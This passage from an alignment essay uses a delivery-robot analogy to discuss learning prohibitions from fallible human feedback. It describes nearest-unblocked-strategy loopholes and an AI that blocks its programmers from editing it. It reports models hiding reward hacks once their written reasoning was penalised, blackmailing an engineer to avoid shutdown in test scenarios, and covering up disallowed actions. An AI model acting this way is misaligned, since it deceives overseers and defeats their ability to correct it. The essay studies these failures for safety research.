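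By Abdolmaleki and colleagues' formula, Polish messages then make up 14 per cent of the total, compared with 29 per cent if the volunteers had rejected only forbidden messages. If the town repeats the process twice more, starting each time from the latest model, the share drops to 2.5 per cent. No volunteer wrote an example in English or said that English was better. The robot writes less Polish purely because of what the volunteers, who could not read it, rejected.

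An experiment by Di and colleagues suggests how much harm rejecting correct solutions by mistake can do. Their method normally requires rejected solutions to be wrong, but one version allowed correct ones among them. Before any of this training, the model averaged 33.3 per cent on five mathematics tests. Training with the requirement raised the average by 1.2 points to 34.5, while training without it lowered the average by 6.3 points to 27.0. The rejected solutions came from a program, though, and people may make such mistakes less often.

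Cheng's argument is also weaker when the people rejecting examples are not experts. It draws on the view, from research into professional skill, that people learn what to avoid through long experience. In Cheng's example, a chess grandmaster wins mostly by avoiding bad moves. If that view is right, beginners lack much of this knowledge, and they will reject some things because they break real limits and others because they don't understand them.

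The town can correct for some of this if it knows how the volunteers go wrong. *Learning with Biased Complementary Labels* (2017) covers people whose choice of which label to rule out depends partly on their own experience. Given the probability that people will rule out each wrong label, the learner can adjust its training and still converge on the best classifier. The volunteers' mistakes are worse because they sometimes rule out a right answer, but a similar estimate would help. Someone who reads Polish could review a sample of the rejected messages and count how many were fine.

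Giving the volunteers a third button would be simpler. At present, rejecting a message can mean "this is forbidden" or "I can't tell what this says". A message that a volunteer can't read shouldn't be sent yet, since it might reveal that a house is empty, but rejecting it shouldn't train the model against writing in Polish. With a separate button for "can't tell", the robot could hold the message back, leave it out of the training data, and ask someone who reads Polish.

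## Whether the prohibitions hold for a learner that outdoes its teachers

After a few years the town buys a better delivery robot. It steers more precisely than any volunteer, remembers every street it has driven along, and compares thousands of routes in the time a person needs to think of one. The town loads it with the prohibitions that the old robot learned, which are all correct but can still fail. The new robot may find a harmful route that no rule covers. It may do something that no person was ever able to do, so people never made a rule about it. Or the prohibitions learned from the volunteers' marks may forbid what the volunteers could see rather than the harm they wanted to prevent.

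### The nearest route that is still open

With the schoolyard forbidden, the volunteers expect the robot to take the canal path, which takes 12 minutes. But the new robot can steer through narrow gaps, and it finds a nine-minute route along the strip of pavement outside the school gate, where parents wait with small children. If the town forbids the strip, the robot switches to a ten-minute route through the school car park.

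Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes the general pattern. A system judges some act X to be the best, and people add a penalty to exclude X. The next-best act is then often a close relative of X that just escapes the penalty. Arbital expects this to keep happening under three conditions:

1. The system chooses acts for their results, or runs some other search that favours X's neighbours for the same reason that it favoured X.
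2. So many acts resemble X that people cannot be sure they have described all the harmful ones.
3. The system has no complete and exact statement of what people value.

In noughts and crosses, people can forbid the centre square and check that no other square serves the same purpose. Chess has too many positions to check, but its rules define winning exactly, so nobody has to keep correcting a chess program's definition of a good result. The delivery robot has neither advantage, because streets vary in too many small ways to check and travel time leaves out most of what the town cares about.

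Arbital's main example is an AI system with the goal of making people happy. It begins by telling jokes and helping with the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so its programmers add a penalty for that, and it switches to cocaine. They penalise every listed drug, and it tries to invent one that isn't on the list. Later patches lead it to pay humans to administer heroin, and then to plan an advertising campaign so that people take it voluntarily. After the last patch, the system goes back to taking out the rubbish, and the problem seems solved. Then it comes up with a plan to alter people's brains to produce their own opiates, and by then it is capable enough to stop the programmers from editing it.

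A rule can therefore work for a weak learner and fail for a strong one without anyone changing it. If a rule has a 95 per cent chance of covering each harmful shortcut, independently of the others, a learner that can find only one shortcut has a 5 per cent chance of finding it open. For a learner that can find ten, the chance that at least one is open is 40 per cent, and for one that can find a hundred it is over 99 per cent. Real rules tend to miss similar cases together, so the last two figures would be lower in practice, but finding more shortcuts can never make the rule safer.

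In a comment on the entry, a reader called Paul agreed that it looked "totally doomed" to maximise something while ruling out a few bad solutions with an ad hoc penalty. He read the argument as a case against that design, which he expected reasonable people not to build. The reply was that advanced systems would probably end up maximising something over a large space of options anyway. The design Paul dismissed is close to the usual formula for constraint learning, which maximises reward subject to a ceiling on cost. In constraint learning the cost comes from evidence about people, so how well the ceiling prevents harm depends on how much of the harm the evidence covers.

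A milder form of the problem doesn't even require a goal, as when unlikelihood training shifted probability from "away" to the equally revealing "out".

Arbital concludes that AI systems should take only the kinds of action that people have actively approved. This is a version of the strict default, and it would stop the robot from using the canal path.

### Changing the rules as fast as the world changes

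After Rohin Shah proposed in 2019 that machines should learn norms, someone asked him about this problem. Shah said it was too early to say how pessimistic he was. He thought nearest unblocked strategies were very likely if the norms were hard-coded and never changed. He thought things might be fine if the norms kept evolving, but the norms would have to evolve at the same rate as the world.

If the robot takes 30 days on average to find a new harmful shortcut, and the volunteers take three days to notice and forbid it, the robot spends about 9 per cent of its days on harmful routes. A better robot that takes three days on average to find one spends about half its days on them, even though the volunteers are no slower.

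So updating works for harms that a town can tolerate for a few days. It doesn't help against a single irreversible accident, and it fails completely once a learner can prevent the update, as at the end of the happiness example.

The rules could change faster if the learner helped to extend them. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that a banned behaviour was probably valuable by the system's own measure, because the system was attempting it. Instead of moving to the nearest behaviour that is still allowed, the system could learn from the bans, or "patches". A system forbidden to give people heroin and then cocaine could infer that people object to drugging in general, before it tried another drug.

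Arbital doubts that a set of human examples would be enough for this. The word "poisonous" covers a very complicated set of molecules, and "not the kind of happiness we meant" probably covers an even more complicated set of cases. Language models make the idea less hopeless than it once looked, because they learn how people use such words from an enormous amount of writing, though a model that has learned what a word means may still not act on it.

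### Norms that assume human limits

The town has no rule against looking at a house from the street, because a passer-by sees little and forgets most of it. The volunteers do it all day. The new robot passes every house twice a day with a camera. At one house it records curtains drawn at noon, a bin left out since Tuesday, no light in the evening and a parcel still on the step.

Suppose 5 per cent of houses are empty, so the odds that any one house is empty are 1 to 19. Suppose also that each of the four signs is three times as common at an empty house as at an occupied one, and independent of the others. One sign raises the chance that the house is empty to 14 per cent. All four together multiply the odds by 81, which raises the chance to 81 per cent. The robot can therefore use signs that anyone may look at to work out that a house is probably empty, which it must not tell a stranger.

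People were free to look because they could do little with a glance. The volunteers' evidence would not reveal the missing rule. Nobody presses a stop button because the robot has noticed a curtain, and the volunteers' own records show only that they never drew such conclusions. They couldn't have, so this proves as little as avoiding a shortcut that nobody can manage. People's inability made a permitted act look forbidden in the canal path example, but with the curtains it hides the need for a prohibition.

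Language models already infer things about their users. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a tool that translates a model's internal state into ordinary text. That text included traits of the user, such as gender or occupation, that one could infer from the context. Such an inference is not wrong in itself and may well improve the answer. But a rule like "don't repeat what someone told you in confidence" does not cover a fact that the model inferred.

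A norm about the outcome would cover more than one about a particular action. "Don't let strangers find out that a house is empty" applies however the robot learned this, whereas "don't read people's post" doesn't apply if the robot can tell from the curtains. But people tend to read a rule as a ban on causing an outcome, not on allowing it. A robot that did the same might keep its list of empty houses on a computer that anyone could open.

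The town could look for such gaps before the new robot starts work. For each thing the robot can do that a person can't, such as remembering every house, someone who understands the robot would need to ask what rule people would have wanted if they could do it too. The volunteers can help answer that question.

### Avoiding what the teachers can see

The new robot writes out its reasoning before each trip, and the volunteers read it. One morning it writes that it will cut across the schoolyard, and a volunteer marks the plan as wrong. The robot can avoid another mark by taking a different route, or by crossing the schoolyard without writing about it.

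Crossing the schoolyard saves four minutes over the canal path. If a penalty K applies only when the written plan mentions the crossing, then crossing openly is worth 4 − K, crossing silently is worth 4, and taking the canal path is worth 0. Crossing silently is therefore the best choice, however large K is.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a similar case at Google, in which a training run accidentally applied a penalty for *reward hacks* to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are ways of getting a good score without doing the task as intended. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Vincent Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small, and no production model came out of it.

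Over the course of training, words connected with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who judged the model by those words alone would have wrongly concluded that it had largely stopped hacking.

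These figures measure different things, but a hypothetical count puts them on one scale. If the model made 1,000 hacks at the start, and the number rose in proportion to the signs of hacking, it would have reached 1,260. The hacks the model didn't mention would have risen from 112 to 459, about four times as many. The hacks it did mention would have fallen only from 888 to 801, which would mean that it also used fewer telltale words when it mentioned a hack.

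In a comparable run where training no longer had access to the reasoning, the frequency of the words stayed about the same throughout, which is good evidence that the penalty caused them to become less frequent. The rise in hacking may have had other causes, since a model trained to score well could learn to hack more even without the penalty. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

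Anthropic has had accidents of the same kind. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT is "chain of thought", the written reasoning) warns that such accidents can mislead people about how current models behave. People may miss bad behaviour or mistake it for an honest error. If developers start a new model's training with reasoning from an affected one, the new model may partly inherit the concealment. The post adds that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on being able to read the reasoning.

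A strong learner may also need to write down less of its reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. He gives this as one reason to inspect models' internal states directly. The volunteers may therefore see less of the new robot's planning even if nobody has taught it to hide anything.

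Penalising the crossing itself is safer, provided that people can detect it. If they catch a share q of the crossings, the penalty has to exceed 4/q minutes to deter crossing, which is 8 minutes if they catch half and 400 if they catch one in a hundred. A learner that gets better at choosing unwatched moments lowers q, so a penalty that was enough for the old robot may be too small for the new one.

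### Teaching cases and teaching reasons

A volunteer who marks a message as wrong gives the robot one example. If the volunteer adds "because a burglar might read it", the robot also has a reason, which it can apply to messages that look nothing like the first one. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared these two kinds of teaching on older Claude models.

Their tests were fictional scenarios that gave a model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. In one, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's average misbehavior rate across three such tests after different kinds of training.

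| Training examples | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

For the plain refusals, the researchers collected about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted a temptation very similar to those in the tests. For the refusals with reasoning, they gave the model extra instructions while it wrote, for example to think carefully about its role and to respect established rules, then deleted these instructions before training. The model resisted in both sets but was more likely to discuss why in the second. When the researchers cut all the sets to 8,000 transcripts, part of the comparison gave similar results, so the amount of data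 does not explain the difference.

The advice was less like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to counsel them. Even so, training on it worked as well as 28 times as much training on test-like scenarios. The model trained on advice also did best overall on a broader audit of its behaviour. Training on refusals in test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky, because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much. The penalty on written reasoning also made misbehaviour harder to detect.

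As the last step in preparing the advice, a model rewrote every answer to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent, hardly lower than with no training. This suggests that training on poorly reasoned advice does little to reduce misbehaviour, although the rewriting may have improved the answers in other ways too.

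Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. With a large enough set of both, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, though the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. One attraction of stories is that a narrator can describe a character's decision as it happens and give the reasons for it.

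The same experiments show how narrowly a model can learn a norm. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models still answered differently when asked about Claude's beliefs than when asked about their own.

Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentioned recent incidents in which Claude and other systems used cyber exploits against real people and tried to cover up disallowed actions. This is compatible with what Kutasov and colleagues found, which is that some training generalizes much further than other training on the tests they could build. They say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour that their tests don't detect. Giving reasons for a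 prohibition appears to make it hold in many more situations, but not in all of them.

This is a reason for the town to ask the volunteers why they mark a route as forbidden. Answering takes one sentence and no skill at driving or writing. But Anthropic's reasons came from a carefully written document, and the volunteers' reasons may be bad. If a volunteer wrongly marks the canal path as forbidden, the robot loses one route. If the volunteer adds "because nobody drives there", the robot may give up every route that people have overlooked.

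### Whether the teachers' mistakes come too

*Weak supervision* means training a strong learner on the judgments of a weaker one. Scattered mistakes tend to cancel out, as in a majority vote, but shared ones survive. Suppose the volunteers let through 10 per cent of messages that contain a door code, because their attention wanders, and 80 per cent of messages like "We'll try again on Monday, when they're back", because they don't see the danger. If the new robot can tell the two kinds of message apart and forbids whatever the volunteers reject more often than not, it will forbid all the door codes and allow all the Monday messages. It then corrects the volunteers' lapses of attention but allows even the 20 per cent of Monday messages that they rejected. Greater ability does not help with the second kind of mistake, since it only makes the robot better at predicting the volunteers' judgments.

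Kutasov and colleagues encountered a supervisor's error of this sort. In one version of the refusal training, they selected transcripts by the score of a *preference model*, a program that rates answers in place of a person. This produced even worse results than the training that gave a small improvement, from 22 to 15 per cent. They believe that the preference model, much like Claude at the time, was poor at identifying proper behaviour in these scenarios.

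A learner can still behave better than a flawed teacher. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted and rewrote the advice that cut its own misbehaviour from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent. Because it had the constitution to refer to, the model could write better examples than its usual conduct would have provided. The researchers chose it over Claude Opus 4 partly because Opus 4 was more prone to misbehave in the scenarios.

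A model can also pick up faults from examples that look clean. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied models trained to copy a teacher model's answers. Removing every answer that shows a bad habit often works surprisingly poorly at keeping the habit out of the trained model. They traced two habits, blackmail in a contrived scenario and confusion about the date, largely to the teacher. For some small sets of questions, replacing the teacher's answers with another model's removed the habits, while dropping the questions did not. They still don't know which features of the remaining answers pass on the habits.

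Engels and Nanda's teacher wrote whole answers, whereas the volunteers mostly give yes-or-no marks. A mark can carry much less of a person's unnoticed habits than a page of text can, which is another reason to collect marks from people whose own work the robot should not copy. Collecting marks does not protect against the Monday messages, because there the marks themselves are at fault.

Greater size does not by itself undo safety training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had practised on, and outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But Chen and colleagues chose problems where success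 could be measured with public benchmarks, partly to avoid relying on fallible human judgment. The volunteers have no benchmark for messages that reveal an empty house. They could start one by asking a police officer to read a few hundred of the messages they let through.
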